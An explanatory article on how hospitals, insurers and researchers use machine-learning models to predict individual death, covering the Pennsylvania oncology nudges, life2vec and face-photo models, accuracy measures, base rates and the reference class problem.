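# Machine learning predictions of individual death: how hospitals and insurers use them and what they do to the people predicted

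## Who predicts death, and what follows from the prediction

A mortality prediction estimates the chance that a person will die within a stated period, such as 30 days, 180 days or one year. Doctors have long made such estimates from experience. Over roughly the last decade, hospitals and insurers have also begun to make them with machine learning. The software analyzes the records of many people known to have died or survived, finds patterns that tend to precede death, and applies them to a new person's record.

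Suppose a woman with lung cancer has a Tuesday appointment at one of the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics. On the Thursday before, software analyzes the electronic records of everyone due in clinic the following week and estimates her chance of dying within 180 days at about one in three. The clinics act on any risk of 10% or more, so her name goes on a list of up to six patients for her oncologist. On the morning of the visit, the oncologist receives a text reminder to consider talking with her about her illness and her wishes, but the woman receives nothing.

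Manz, Parikh and colleagues tested this arrangement in 2019 (*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, 2020). Patients on the lists typically had a one-in-three risk of dying. A nudge is a message or default that steers a choice without removing any option; here, the oncologist could switch the reminders off. A flag is the mark a system puts on a person in this way. The clinics' lists described flagged patients as people "who may benefit from" a conversation, although they were listed because of their risk of dying. The messages have since become routine at the cancer centre (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, 2024).

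### Hospitals, insurers and researchers

Besides prompting a talk, a flag can lead a hospital to refer the person to a specialist team. *Recognising dying* (Lester, Tavabie and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Palliative Connect, in which a mortality model triggered a palliative care consultation for hospital inpatients. Hospitals can make these referrals opt-in, where the clinician has to accept the suggestion before anything happens, or opt-out, where the referral goes ahead unless the clinician cancels it. *Proactive Identification of Palliative Care Patients*, an August 2026 article from the Center to Advance Palliative Care, reports that a current trial at the US hospital group MedStar Health is comparing both with ordinary referral. That trial selects patients by the needs clinicians have recorded, not by their predicted risk of death.

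A hospital can also watch the person more closely. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of an alert that automatically calls the rapid response team, the staff who go to the bedside when a ward patient gets worse. With the alert in place, the team went out more often and fewer inpatients died. The study found only an association, so other changes in the hospital may account for some of the drop in deaths. The alert is meant to help staff prevent a death, whereas the Pennsylvania messages were meant to get oncologists to discuss patients' wishes in preparation for one.

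The most serious use of these predictions is in decisions to stop treatment. When intensive care doctors expect a patient to die or never wake, they and the family may agree to turn off the ventilator, and an estimate of the patient's prospects may strongly influence that decision.

Life insurers use predictions of death to set prices. They have always sorted applicants into risk classes. A 2024 essay from the Society of Actuaries explains that a model can learn how mortality rates relate to the facts an insurer holds about each applicant, and then estimate the risk of a single policy. In NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a 2023 survey by the association of US state insurance regulators, 33 of 50 companies were using, planning to use or exploring machine learning to assign risk classes, and 29 of the 33 already had it in production. The regulators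 counted fairly traditional statistical models as machine learning. The companies reported 48 models for this purpose, 29 of which assigned the class with no human intervention.

Researchers form the remaining group. Some train models on whole life histories, as a team in Denmark did with life2vec, which uses national records of people's health, work and income. Others work with hospital data, and most of their models are never used in patient care. Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, reviewed 121 studies, 51 of which predicted death or survival. Only 21 of the 121 had reached prospective testing or use in a clinic.

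### Palliative care, hospice and the conversations before them

Palliative care aims to relieve symptoms and distress in serious illness, and Zaidi and colleagues include psychological, social and spiritual needs as well as physical ones. A patient can have it alongside chemotherapy or surgery. Hospice is care for people near death, who usually choose it instead of treatment meant to prolong life.

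In the United States, patients qualify for hospice if their estimated life expectancy is six months or less, as the doctor Julia Smith notes in a commentary printed with Christakis and Lamont (2000), *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*. The Pennsylvania model uses the same period, 180 days. British clinicians describe people with a terminal, progressive disease as approaching the "end of life" when they expect them to live less than a year.

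In advance care planning, a person discusses and records what care they would want if they became unable to say. A serious illness conversation is one type of advance care planning, a structured talk in which the clinician, the patient and often the family discuss what the patient understands about the prognosis, what matters most to the patient and what the patient wants from treatment. It concerns present care as much as care after a future loss of capacity. In the Pennsylvania records, any note about a patient's goals and wishes counted as advance care planning, but only a note on the conversation template counted as a serious illness conversation.

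Life-sustaining treatment, such as a ventilator, is treatment without which the patient would probably die soon. Patients can receive palliative care alongside it, but hospice patients have usually declined it. It is also the treatment people most need to discuss in advance, because a patient on a ventilator can rarely take part in the discussion.

Smith's commentary describes her treatment of a woman in her sixties with metastatic breast cancer, who came into hospital with stomach bleeding that seemed unrelated to the cancer. Smith thought the bleeding was reversible and did not want to frighten her, so she did not bring up resuscitation or advance directives (written instructions about future care). That night the woman went into shock, and staff put a tube into her airway and moved her to intensive care. Her husband was distraught, and angry that the hospital had treated her this way.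 A day later he and Smith agreed to do nothing more to delay her death, and he stayed at her side for more than 24 hours until she died.

### Why anyone wants the prediction

Smith blamed her own optimism, and the best-known evidence on the subject suggests that such optimism is common among doctors. In 1996 Christakis and Lamont telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to five hospice programmes in Chicago and asked how long each patient had to live. They obtained usable estimates from 343 doctors for 468 patients. They counted an estimate as accurate if the patient's actual survival was within a third of it. By that measure, 20% of the estimates were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. On average the doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3. They were giving their best guess to a researcher, so kindness to the patient does not explain the overestimates.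 Doctors who had known the patient longer were more likely to be wrong.

The factor of 5.3 needs care, however, because it is an average of ratios and the patients were very ill, with a median survival of 24 days. If a doctor expects two months and the patient dies in four days, the estimate is fifteen times the actual survival, but no estimate can be more than 100% too short. The 251 patients who died within a month account for most of the average overestimate. Doctors overestimated their survival by 795% on average, compared with 71% for patients who lived beyond 180 days.

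Results vary considerably in other studies. *Physicians' clinical prediction of survival in head and neck cancer patients* reports figures close to the Chicago ones, with 18% of forecasts accurate and 59% too optimistic. Orlovic, Droney and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life*, found fewer errors and less optimism in 98,187 London care records, where clinicians had chosen between days, weeks, months and a year or more. The clinicians were right for 62% of patients, too optimistic for 23% and too pessimistic for 15%. Much of that accuracy came from the shortest and longest categories, which are easier to predict. Among people whom clinicians expected to live for "months", 32% did so, 30% died sooner and 37% were still alive after a year.

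Doctors also underestimate survival. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, eight oncologists estimated survival for 200 patients and underestimated it in 43.5% of cases, nearly twice as often as they overestimated it. These patients lived a median of 7.6 months, much longer than the Chicago group. White, Reid and colleagues (2016) reviewed 42 studies in *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* and found that the share of correct forecasts ranged from 23% to 78%, with no profession or specialty reliably more accurate than the rest.

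It seems that clinicians are often wrong, and that they lean towards optimism most clearly with people who are close to death. Manz and colleagues cite earlier research showing that oncologists identify fewer than half of the patients who have no more than 6 to 12 months to live. That figure may be more useful to a hospital deciding whether to install a model, because these are the patients the model is supposed to flag.

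The other reason for wanting predictions is that many people die with no record of what they wanted. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, found that only 42 of the 215 patients who died in the period before their clinics began receiving messages (19.5%) had a documented serious illness conversation. Some of the others may have had a conversation that nobody recorded in the right place. The problem extends beyond one hospital group. According to *Core Elements of Goals of Care Initiatives Across Eight Health Systems* (2026), these conversations often happen late in a serious illness or not at all.

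Besides optimism, Takvorian and colleagues list avoidance, lack of time, poor training and the fear of taking away a patient's hope as explanations. Better risk estimates do little to address these, which is presumably why the Pennsylvania team sent reminders as well as the estimates.

### Older scores

Clinicians had tools for predicting death long before machine learning. One is the "surprise question", in which clinicians ask themselves whether a patient's death in the coming year would surprise them. Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, pooled studies covering 68,829 patients and found a sensitivity of 0.69, meaning that clinicians using the question missed about three in ten of the patients who died. Lester and colleagues cite a review in which about half of the patients whose death would not have surprised clinicians were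 still alive at the end of the year. Clinicians also use checklists of decline, such as the Supportive and Palliative Care Indicators Tool, and scales that rate how well patients can look after themselves.

Intensive care doctors used more numerical methods. APACHE, the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation, dates from 1981. Its second version assigns points for twelve measurements such as blood pressure and oxygen level, for age and for chronic illness, and a higher total means a higher risk of dying in hospital. In the 1990s the American SUPPORT study produced a model that estimated a seriously ill patient's chance of surviving six months, and its investigators also asked the patients' physicians for their own estimates. In a commentary for CancerNetwork, Zhong and Lynn compared the physicians' estimates with the model's, rather than with actual survival, and saw no evident tendency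 towards optimism or pessimism.

Staff on hospital wards across the NHS in England use NEWS2, which turns a patient's vital signs into a score that warns of deterioration. It leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, and it produces many false alarms, according to the 2026 paper *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*.

Machine learning models developed from these scores and serve the same purpose with far more data. Unlike the older tools, they don't depend on someone thinking to assess a particular patient. A doctor who does not suspect that a patient is dying may never ask the surprise question, but the Pennsylvania software scored everyone with an appointment.

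### How to describe a prediction's accuracy

Five terms come up whenever people argue about whether such a model works:

- The base rate is the share of the whole group that dies within the period, before anyone makes a prediction.
- The threshold is the predicted risk at or above which the system acts.
- Discrimination is how well a model ranks the people who die above the people who do not, and its usual measure, the AUC, runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for a perfect ranking.
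- Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk, so that of people with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% die.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who do die within the period.

In their trial at the Pennsylvania clinics, Manz and colleagues recorded 1,417 deaths among 20,506 patients, a base rate of 6.9%. Of the 2,261 patients whose predicted risk was above the 10% threshold, 795 had died by the end of follow-up, a positive predictive value of 35.2%. Among the patients below the threshold, 3.4% died.

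Discrimination and calibration are easy to confuse. If a programmer halved every risk produced by a well-calibrated model, the ranking of patients and the AUC would stay the same, but every number would be wrong. For discrimination by human forecasters, White and colleagues found AUCs of 0.74 to 0.78, which researchers generally call acceptable, in the few studies where clinicians gave a probability of survival. For calibration, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, asked oncologists to estimate, for each new patient with incurable cancer, how long the worst-off 10% of similar patients would live. About 10% of the patients died sooner than estimated.

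Predictions of death can have a high positive predictive value and still miss many deaths. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, a study of 1,833 people with incurable cancer, doctors who predicted death within a week were right 77% of the time, but they predicted only 37% of the deaths that occurred within a week.

None of these measures covers what happens after the oncologist reads the text message. They leave open whether the woman with lung cancer gets better care because of the message or only different care, whether she should have known about the prediction, and whether anyone should have asked her first. Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. If a doctor treats a patient less actively because her risk is high, and she then dies, her death will count as a correct prediction even if fuller treatment would have saved her.

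## How the models work, from hospital records to life-event sequences

The one-in-three risk for the woman with lung cancer comes from a formula that researchers fitted to the records of earlier patients, already knowing which of them had died. Hospital models differ in their data and mathematics, but developers build most of them in much the same order. The Danish team built life2vec in that order too, using records of people's jobs and incomes as well as their illnesses.

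### From patient records to a flag

Developers first choose the moment at which the model will make its prediction. For the Pennsylvania cancer model, that moment is a visit to an oncology practice. Patients come back many times, so the researchers chose one visit per patient at random, as *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* describes. Otherwise, patients with the most visits would have dominated the data.

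Next, developers collect what the record held at that moment. The model takes in 559 items per patient, according to *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization*. All of them come from structured fields, the parts of a record with a fixed format, such as laboratory results and diagnosis codes. Developers have to exclude anything that staff entered later. If the training data included a hospice referral from the week after the visit, the model would do very well in tests and much worse in the clinic, where later referrals are not yet available. Researchers call this information leakage.

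Each patient then needs a label, which for the Pennsylvania model is whether the patient died within 180 days of the visit. Hospital records miss some deaths, so the researchers used the earliest date of death in either the hospital's own records or the Death Master File. The US Social Security Administration compiles that file from reports by relatives, funeral directors, banks and postal authorities. A patient whose death appeared in neither source would count as a survivor.

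The period in the label depends on the decision the model is meant to inform. Elfiky, Pany and colleagues (2018) used 30 days in *Development and Application of a Machine Learning Approach to Assess Short-term Mortality* because they wanted to help patients and doctors decide whether to start chemotherapy. The Pennsylvania researchers checked their models against deaths within 180 days and within 500 days. A patient may have a low risk of dying within a month and a high risk of dying within a year, so two models with different periods can give her very different numbers without either being wrong.

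The Pennsylvania team trained its models on 70% of the patients and held back the other 30% for testing. It split the data by patient, so that nobody appeared in both groups. It then fitted three types of model, of which logistic regression is the simplest. Logistic regression gives each item in the record a weight, adds up the weighted items and a baseline to get a total s, and turns the total into a probability:

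risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the baseline is −3, a low level of albumin (a blood protein that tends to fall in advanced illness) adds 1.2, and a recent emergency admission adds 1.1. A patient with neither has a total of −3 and a risk of about 5%. A patient with both has a total of −0.7 and a risk of about 33%.

The computer adjusts the weights until a penalty, summed over all the training patients, is as low as possible. The usual penalty is −ln(risk) for a patient who died and −ln(1 − risk) for one who survived. A predicted risk of 33% gives a penalty of about 1.1 if the patient dies and 0.4 if the patient survives. A predicted risk of 1% gives a penalty of 4.6 if the patient dies, so confident predictions that turn out wrong add the most to the total.

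The team's other two models were ensembles, which combine many small models. The clinics use a type called gradient boosting. The computer builds a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the record, and checks where the tree's predictions were wrong. It then builds another tree to correct those errors, and repeats this many times. Trees can pick up combinations that a simple sum misses, such as a blood result that signals danger only in patients who have also lost weight.

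The finished model gives each patient a score. Its AUC is 0.89, which means that about 89% of the time, a randomly chosen patient who died within 180 days would have a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not.

The threshold is chosen separately from training. A threshold above the Pennsylvania clinics' 10% would have given oncologists shorter lists but missed more of the patients who died, so the choice depends on how many conversations the staff have time for as well as on the model.

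### Buying a model with the record system

Hospitals can use a vendor's model instead of building their own. Epic, a company that sells electronic record software to hospitals, supplies the End of Life Care Index, which estimates an adult's chance of dying within one year. Epic designed it for adults in general, whereas the Pennsylvania team trained its model on cancer patients from its own hospitals.

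A model built elsewhere needs testing on local patients because hospitals keep records differently. If one hospital orders a blood test for everyone and another orders it only for patients the staff are worried about, a missing result means something different at each. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran, 2025) compares Epic's index with an academic model designed for cancer patients, using the records of 1,399 outpatients with metastatic cancer. Medical centres were already using the index, but the researchers knew of no earlier independent validation. These patients are a small and very ill part of the population Epic designed the index for, so the study cannot show how well it works for everyone else.

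Epic's software also offers a Life Index, which likewise gives a one-year risk. Filadora, Snyder and Donaldson (2026), in *Coming Soon*, told staff at a hospital group in Buffalo, New York, that it would go live there on 28 April 2026. The software updates the index as staff add to the record. Clinicians can hover over the index on the patient's page to read the risk, along with the diagnoses and other factors that contributed to it. The Pennsylvania oncologists instead receive a message.

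### life2vec: a life as a sequence of events

The life2vec model uses the order and timing of events in a person's life over eight years, most of them outside medicine, whereas the hospital models use a set of values describing a patient on one day. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024), published online in December 2023, describes the model, which draws on Danish national registers covering about six million people. The registers record each taxable income a person receives, with details such as job, industry and place of residence, and each hospital contact, with the diagnosis.

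The team trained the model on records from 2008 to 2015 for 3,252,086 people, far fewer than six million. These were residents aged 25 to 70 who had at least 12 income records in 2015. To predict death, the team narrowed the group to the 2,301,993 people aged 35 to 65, because few people die at younger ages and the risk is already high for everyone at older ages.

The team then rewrote each record as a short "sentence" in an artificial language with a vocabulary of 2,043 codes. A month's pay might become four codes, for the banking industry, the town of Køge, an income level and the job of manager. A hospital visit might become codes for a diagnosis and for outpatient care. The team divided income into 100 levels and grouped the diagnoses into 704 categories.

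Every event also carries the person's age and the number of days since 1 January 2008, so an event on 24 February 2012 falls on day 1,516. A sentence at the start gives the person's sex, month and year of birth, and Danish or foreign origin. A sequence can hold up to 2,560 codes. For the about 1% of people with longer sequences, the team dropped the earliest events.

### The transformer and its training

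life2vec is a transformer, the type of neural network used in modern language models. The network stores each code as a vector, here a list of 280 numbers, and passes the vectors through several layers of calculation. In each layer, a step called attention updates every vector with information from the others:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each code. It multiplies the query of one code by the keys of the others to measure how relevant each is. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network uses those weights to average the values. A period of sick leave in 2010 can therefore change how the network represents a diagnosis in 2014. Full attention, which compares every pair of codes, takes too much computing power on long sequences, so part of life2vec's attention covers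 only 38 neighbouring codes and the rest uses an approximation across the whole sequence.

The team trained the network in two stages. The first, pretraining, used no information about who had died. The team picked 30% of the codes in each sequence, replaced most of them with a blank marker, and trained the network to predict the originals from the surrounding codes. It also swapped the contents of events in about a tenth of the sequences and trained the network to detect the wrong order.

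The model received the 100 income levels as unrelated labels, but after pretraining their vectors ran in order from the lowest income to the highest. The vector for stomach cancer lay close to those for lung and colon cancer. When the team repeated the pretraining with different random starting points and different samples of people, the arrangement of the vectors stayed broadly similar.

In fine-tuning, the second stage, the team replaced the part of the network that filled in blanks with a new part that predicts whether a person died in the four years after 1 January 2016. The network condenses the person's whole sequence into a single vector, which the team calls a person-summary, and computes a score between 0 and 1 from it.

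Some people had emigrated or disappeared from the registers, so the team could not be sure that everyone without a recorded death had survived. It therefore used a training method that treats people without a recorded death as unlabelled, not as survivors. It also resampled the data so that the network trained on roughly equal numbers of people with and without a recorded death. Deaths at these ages are much rarer in the population, so a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of dying.

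### How well life2vec predicted death

The team had set aside 15% of the people for testing, and it measured accuracy on 100,000 of them. It compared life2vec with simpler models, including a life table that uses only age and sex. The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* contains these results:

| Model | Corrected MCC | Corrected balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
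| life2vec | 0.413 | 78.8% |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.369 | 77.8% |
| Feed-forward neural network | 0.340 | 76.8% |
| Logistic regression | 0.149 | 63.9% |
| Life table | 0.059 | 55.5% |

The claim that life2vec predicts death with 78% accuracy comes from its balanced accuracy of 78.8%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deaths the model identified and the share of survivors it identified. A model that predicted survival for everyone would score 50%. The figure does not measure the share of people predicted to die who did die, which depends heavily on how rare death is in the group.

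The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely predictions and outcomes agree, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect agreement. The team corrected both the MCC and balanced accuracy for the people whose outcomes it did not know. Its claim that life2vec outperformed the other models by 11% refers to the MCC, which was 0.41 for life2vec and 0.37 for the recurrent network. Life2vec's balanced accuracy was one percentage point higher than that network's.

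The recurrent network, an older design that works through a sequence step by step, used the same life sequences as life2vec. Both predicted death much better than the life table or a logistic regression that used only counts of how often each code appeared. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the detailed records and from neural networks in general, and only a little from life2vec's transformer design. Savcisens and colleagues say they had no prior reason to expect life2vec to beat the recurrent network. They value it more because the same pretrained vectors can help predict other things, such as people's answers to a personality questionnaire.

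The team also retrained the model with parts of the data missing. Without any health records, its balanced accuracy was 76.4%, only 2.4 points lower than with the full data. Removing job type, industry, sector and employment status as well lowered it to 73.7%, with little left beyond income, tax bracket, place of residence and the background facts. The MCC fell more steeply, from 0.413 to 0.319 and then 0.278. The model can therefore predict death moderately well from little more than financial and address data, which may interest insurers.

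To find out which features moved the prediction towards death, the team compared the person-summaries of people with a feature, such as a high income, with those of people without it. The team found the direction in the vector space that best separated the two groups, then measured how the prediction changed along it. High income and a managerial job moved the prediction towards survival. Being male, having a mental health diagnosis and doing skilled manual work moved it towards death. These are associations in Danish records, and the method cannot show that a promotion would lengthen anyone's life.

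life2vec also missed deaths that the records gave little sign of. The team looked at five people who died although the model placed them in or near its lowest-risk region. Two died in accidents, one of a heart attack, one of brain cancer and one of cervical cancer.

### What the life2vec team rules out

The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* includes a model card, a standard document in which developers state what a model is for and where it fails. The model is intended for researchers based in Denmark and staff at the national statistics office, who may use it to study how events and outcomes relate across the population. The card lists judgments about specific individuals, public release, and use by governments or private institutions as outside the model's purpose.

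The card also reports that the model found a smaller share of the deaths that came later in the four years and performed worse for older people within the 35 to 65 range. Its performance differed considerably between people born in Denmark and people born elsewhere, perhaps because the groups are so different in size. Because of COVID-19, the team cannot promise that the model works after 2020, and it placed no fairness constraints on the training. People who avoid doctors leave few health records, and the income requirement excluded residents without regular recorded payments.

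Savcisens and colleagues call life2vec a research prototype and say that anyone wanting to use it, even to inform public policy, would first need to audit its fairness and how well its predictions can be explained. Danish rules forbid using such a model for automated decisions about individuals. It remains a research model, and nobody can use it to look up their own risk of death.

### Models since life2vec

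Delphi-2M, which an international team published in *Nature* in September 2025, applies a similar idea to disease alone. It is a GPT-type transformer, so it predicts the next event from earlier ones, whereas life2vec fills gaps using events on both sides. The team trained it on the disease histories of about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British research project that follows volunteers over many years, along with facts such as sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. Given a person's history, it estimates their future rates of more than 1,000 diseases and of death. It can also generate possible disease histories for up to the next 20 years.

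The team then tested Delphi-2M on 1.9 million Danes without retraining it, whereas life2vec has not been tested on a second population. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and better off than the average Briton, so Delphi-2M's estimates may be less accurate for other people. Delphi-2M is a research model, and hospitals do not use it in care.

In November 2026 a University of Copenhagen team published a model that predicts death from a photograph of the face alone. Staff in crowded emergency departments sometimes photograph patients to avoid mixing them up. The team trained neural networks on nearly 28,000 such pictures from Herlev hospital, as InternetUA's *Вчені створили ШІ, який оцінює ризик смерті за фото* (2026) reports. The model's AUC was 0.80 for death within three days and 0.77 for death within 30 days.

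Pearson (2026), in *Face-gazing AI outperforms standard means of predicting mortality*, reports that a model using photographs of patients' faces predicted death better than standard scores based on vital signs, blood tests and triage levels. The photographs also helped identify some patients whom an early warning score had rated as low risk but who died about as often as patients in higher-risk groups. The model appears to rely heavily on the area around the eyes, since its accuracy fell markedly when the eyes were hidden.

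It is less clear that the model would work on arrival, when emergency staff decide whom to treat first. InternetUA describes the photographs as taken at admission, but according to MATR's *AI Predicts Patient Mortality Using Smartphone Photos with High Accuracy* (2026), most were taken about six days later, when the effects of illness and treatment may be easier to see. The team plans to test photographs taken on arrival at several hospitals, covering a range of skin tones and lighting. The model is still at the research stage, and the team sees it as one input alongside vital signs, laboratory results and records.

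FaceAge, software from researchers at Harvard and the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, estimates a person's age from a photograph. Cancer patients who look older than they are tend to die sooner. In one test, ten clinicians and researchers used 100 photographs of patients having palliative radiotherapy to predict short-term survival. Mass General Brigham reports that their predictions were only slightly better than chance, even when they knew the patients' ages and cancer status, and improved significantly once they also had the FaceAge estimates. A study of 2,276 patients found that those whose faces aged more slowly between courses of radiotherapy survived longer, according to Harvard Gazette's *Predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (2026).

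The Harvard group trained its newest model, from October 2026, in the same two stages as life2vec. It pretrained the model on more than 40 million photographs of faces, then fine-tuned it on cancer patients to predict survival. The Chinese commentator 老孙去也 (2026) writes in *AI开始给人“看相”，还能预卜生死* that the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk died at 3.23 times the rate of the quarter with the lowest. He points out that a ratio between groups does not give any one patient's chance of dying, and that a doctor who has examined a wasted, exhausted patient may already know what the photograph shows. Neither the Harvard nor the Copenhagen researchers have shown that patients do better when doctors adjust treatment to the score.

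## What a predicted risk says about one person

Suppose a model gives a woman a 20% risk of dying within a year. Whether she lives or dies, the outcome can't show that the number was wrong, because a 20% risk allows for both. What the number means therefore has to depend on something other than her own case.

A predicted 20% risk of dying within a year is most often read as a frequency: of a large number of people like the person predicted, about 20% die within a year. Developers can test this claim by checking the model's calibration. It is harder to say how a group's death rate becomes the risk of one member. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Dawid (2014) discusses this problem using the example of Sam, a man who may or may not die in the next 12 months. Strictly, the frequency reading covers repeated trials under identical conditions, such as tosses of one coin. It does not strictly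 apply to Sam, because nobody matches the people in the mortality records in every relevant respect.

A competing interpretation treats a probability as the odds at which a particular forecaster would bet, given what she knows. The 20% then describes the forecaster's knowledge, so a doctor and a model can give Sam different numbers without either number being wrong. This interpretation also sets an easier condition for applying a group's death rate to Sam, which is that the forecaster has no reason to tell him apart from the others. People who have met Sam usually have such a reason. For example, a nurse who has seen him stop for breath halfway down a corridor knows something that his age group's death rate leaves out.

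### One person, many groups

To estimate a person's risk of death, forecasters choose a few characteristics, such as age, sex, smoking and exercise, and use the death rate among people who share them with that person. A model estimates P(death within a year | X), where X is the recorded characteristics. Each choice of X gives a different number. Among women of 70, perhaps 2% die within a year. Among women of 70 with a certain cancer it might be 50%, and among those with the cancer who can still do their own shopping, 25%. One woman can belong to all three groups. Philosophers call the problem of which group's rate to use for her the reference class problem, and John Venn described it in 1866.

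Adding more detail about a woman does not settle which group's death rate is her own risk. Each new characteristic shrinks the group, until she is its only member and its death rate is either 0% or 100%, which nobody can know in advance. The rate might settle at a stable value before then, but Dawid knows of little evidence that it does. He thinks group rates are very useful to people making decisions, but he objects to treating them as a property of the person, like her weight.

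This problem matters in practice because two equally good models can disagree about the same patient. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, shows this with six patients, three of whom die. There are nine ways to divide them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom die, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom dies. All nine have the same calibration and discrimination, but each patient who dies is in the low-risk group in three of them, and each survivor is in the high-risk group in three.

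Two models that perform similarly across a group of real patients can still give the same patient very different risks. Stern describes a 1995 comparison in which Lemeshow and colleagues applied two intensive care models, APACHE II and MPM II, to 11,320 patients. The models had similar discrimination and calibration, and their average predictions differed by one percentage point. But their estimated risks of death were more than 20 points apart for 19.8% of the patients, and 10 to 20 points apart for another 19.1%. Each model uses a dozen or so risk factors, and the only three they share are coma, creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and blood oxygen.

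Both models can pass a calibration test because the usual test is weak. In Dawid's example, it rains every second day, and a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every evening is perfectly calibrated but unhelpful. A stricter test would check the forecasts within every subgroup that the available information can identify, such as days that follow a dry day. Dawid shows that two forecasters who use the same information and both pass this stricter test must agree in the long run. Forecasters who use different information can keep disagreeing. Because the result applies to a long series, it does not settle the number for any one person in it.

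### How far apart can good models be?

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured the disagreement on a much larger scale, though for a diagnosis rather than death. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour was malignant. The models differed in statistical method, in the handling of missing data and measurements, and in which of three hospitals supplied the patients. The researchers then ran every model on the same 100 women.

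The models ranked patients very well, with an average AUC of 0.92 to 0.93. But even when each model was trained on 10,000 patients, the middle 95% of the estimates for each woman spanned 39 percentage points on average, and for one woman they spanned 99. When the researchers kept the method and the hospital fixed and changed only the random sample of training patients, the average span was 4 points. A larger dataset therefore reduces the uncertainty from sampling, which was already small, but does little about the rest. A hospital normally has one model that gives one number, so it doesn't see this variation.

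Malignancy was common in this group, at 37%, and Barreñada and colleagues expect narrower ranges for rarer events. A narrow range can still matter if it includes the threshold. The study used a 10% threshold, as the Pennsylvania clinics did, and on average 11% of the models' predictions fell on the opposite side of it from the majority.

A margin of error beside a patient's predicted 20% risk would have to describe uncertainty about the 20% itself. Some researchers who study predictions of violence have tried to calculate a different kind of margin. In their example, a player wins if a card drawn from a full deck is not a diamond, and they gave his 75% chance of winning a single draw a margin of 12% to 99%. Dawid rejects this calculation because the deck is known, so the chance is exactly 75% and only the outcome of the draw is uncertain. No one can calculate a patient's risk exactly, so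 both her outcome and the 20% are uncertain.

Experts disagree about how hospitals should use such models. Lemeshow and colleagues thought the intensive care models suitable for comparing units, sorting patients for trials and discussing prognosis, but not for deciding the care of individual patients. Barreñada and colleagues argue that a decision rule is justified if patients as a group do better under it, even if another equally useful model would have led to different treatment for some of them. That seems reasonable for choosing whom to invite to a conversation, where a wrong choice does little harm. It is much harder to accept when doctors cannot reverse the decision, because nothing can then be changed for a patient whom another model would have scored differently.

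### Counting the Pennsylvania flags

The results from the Pennsylvania clinics show what a flag meant for the people who passed the threshold and for those who did not. Manz and colleagues give the numbers for all four combinations of prediction and outcome:

| Predicted risk | Died | Did not die | Total | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more (flagged) | 795 | 1,466 | 2,261 | 35.2% |
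| Under 10% (not flagged) | 622 | 17,623 | 18,245 | 3.4% |
| All patients | 1,417 | 19,089 | 20,506 | 6.9% |

The table includes deaths up to the end of follow-up, rather than within 180 days of each prediction, so it is only a rough test of the 180-day forecast.

An oncologist who took the flag to mean "this patient will die soon" would have been wrong about 1,466 of the 2,261 people, or 65%. The model could still be a good one, because if it is well calibrated, two out of three people with a predicted risk of one in three should live. The woman with lung cancer and a one-in-three risk will probably be alive 180 days later. The 35.2% of flagged patients who died is also an average, since the clinics put everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more on the same kind of list, whether their risk was 12% or 80%.

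The second row matters as much to a hospital that wants every patient to have a conversation before they die. Of the 1,417 patients who died, 622 (44%) were not flagged. The unflagged group was eight times as large as the flagged group, so even a low death rate produced many deaths. An unflagged patient's risk was about half the clinics' average, which is some reassurance.

### The same accuracy with different base rates

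The positive predictive value depends on the base rate as well as on the model. Let s be the share of deaths that a model flags, c the share of survivors that it correctly leaves unflagged, and b the base rate. Then:

positive predictive value = s × b / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b))

Take a model that is right for 78% of the people who die and 78% of the people who live, and apply it to 10,000 people:

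| Base rate | Deaths | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 78 | 2,178 | 3.5% |
| 7% | 700 | 546 | 2,046 | 21% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 3,900 | 1,100 | 78% |

In a population where 1% of people die, more than 96 of every 100 people the model flags survive. A flagged person's risk is still three and a half times the average. But someone who read that the model was "78% accurate" and was then flagged would probably think she had a 78% chance of dying.

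The figure usually given for life2vec is 78%. The preprint suggests that few people in the test group had died, because Savcisens and colleagues write that they divided people into training and test groups entirely at random. They mention evening out the numbers of deaths and survivors only in the details of training. Some accounts, however, say the developers stated that half of the people in the test had died. If that were so, the last row of the table would describe the test, and the first row would be closer to how the model would perform among Danes of working age.

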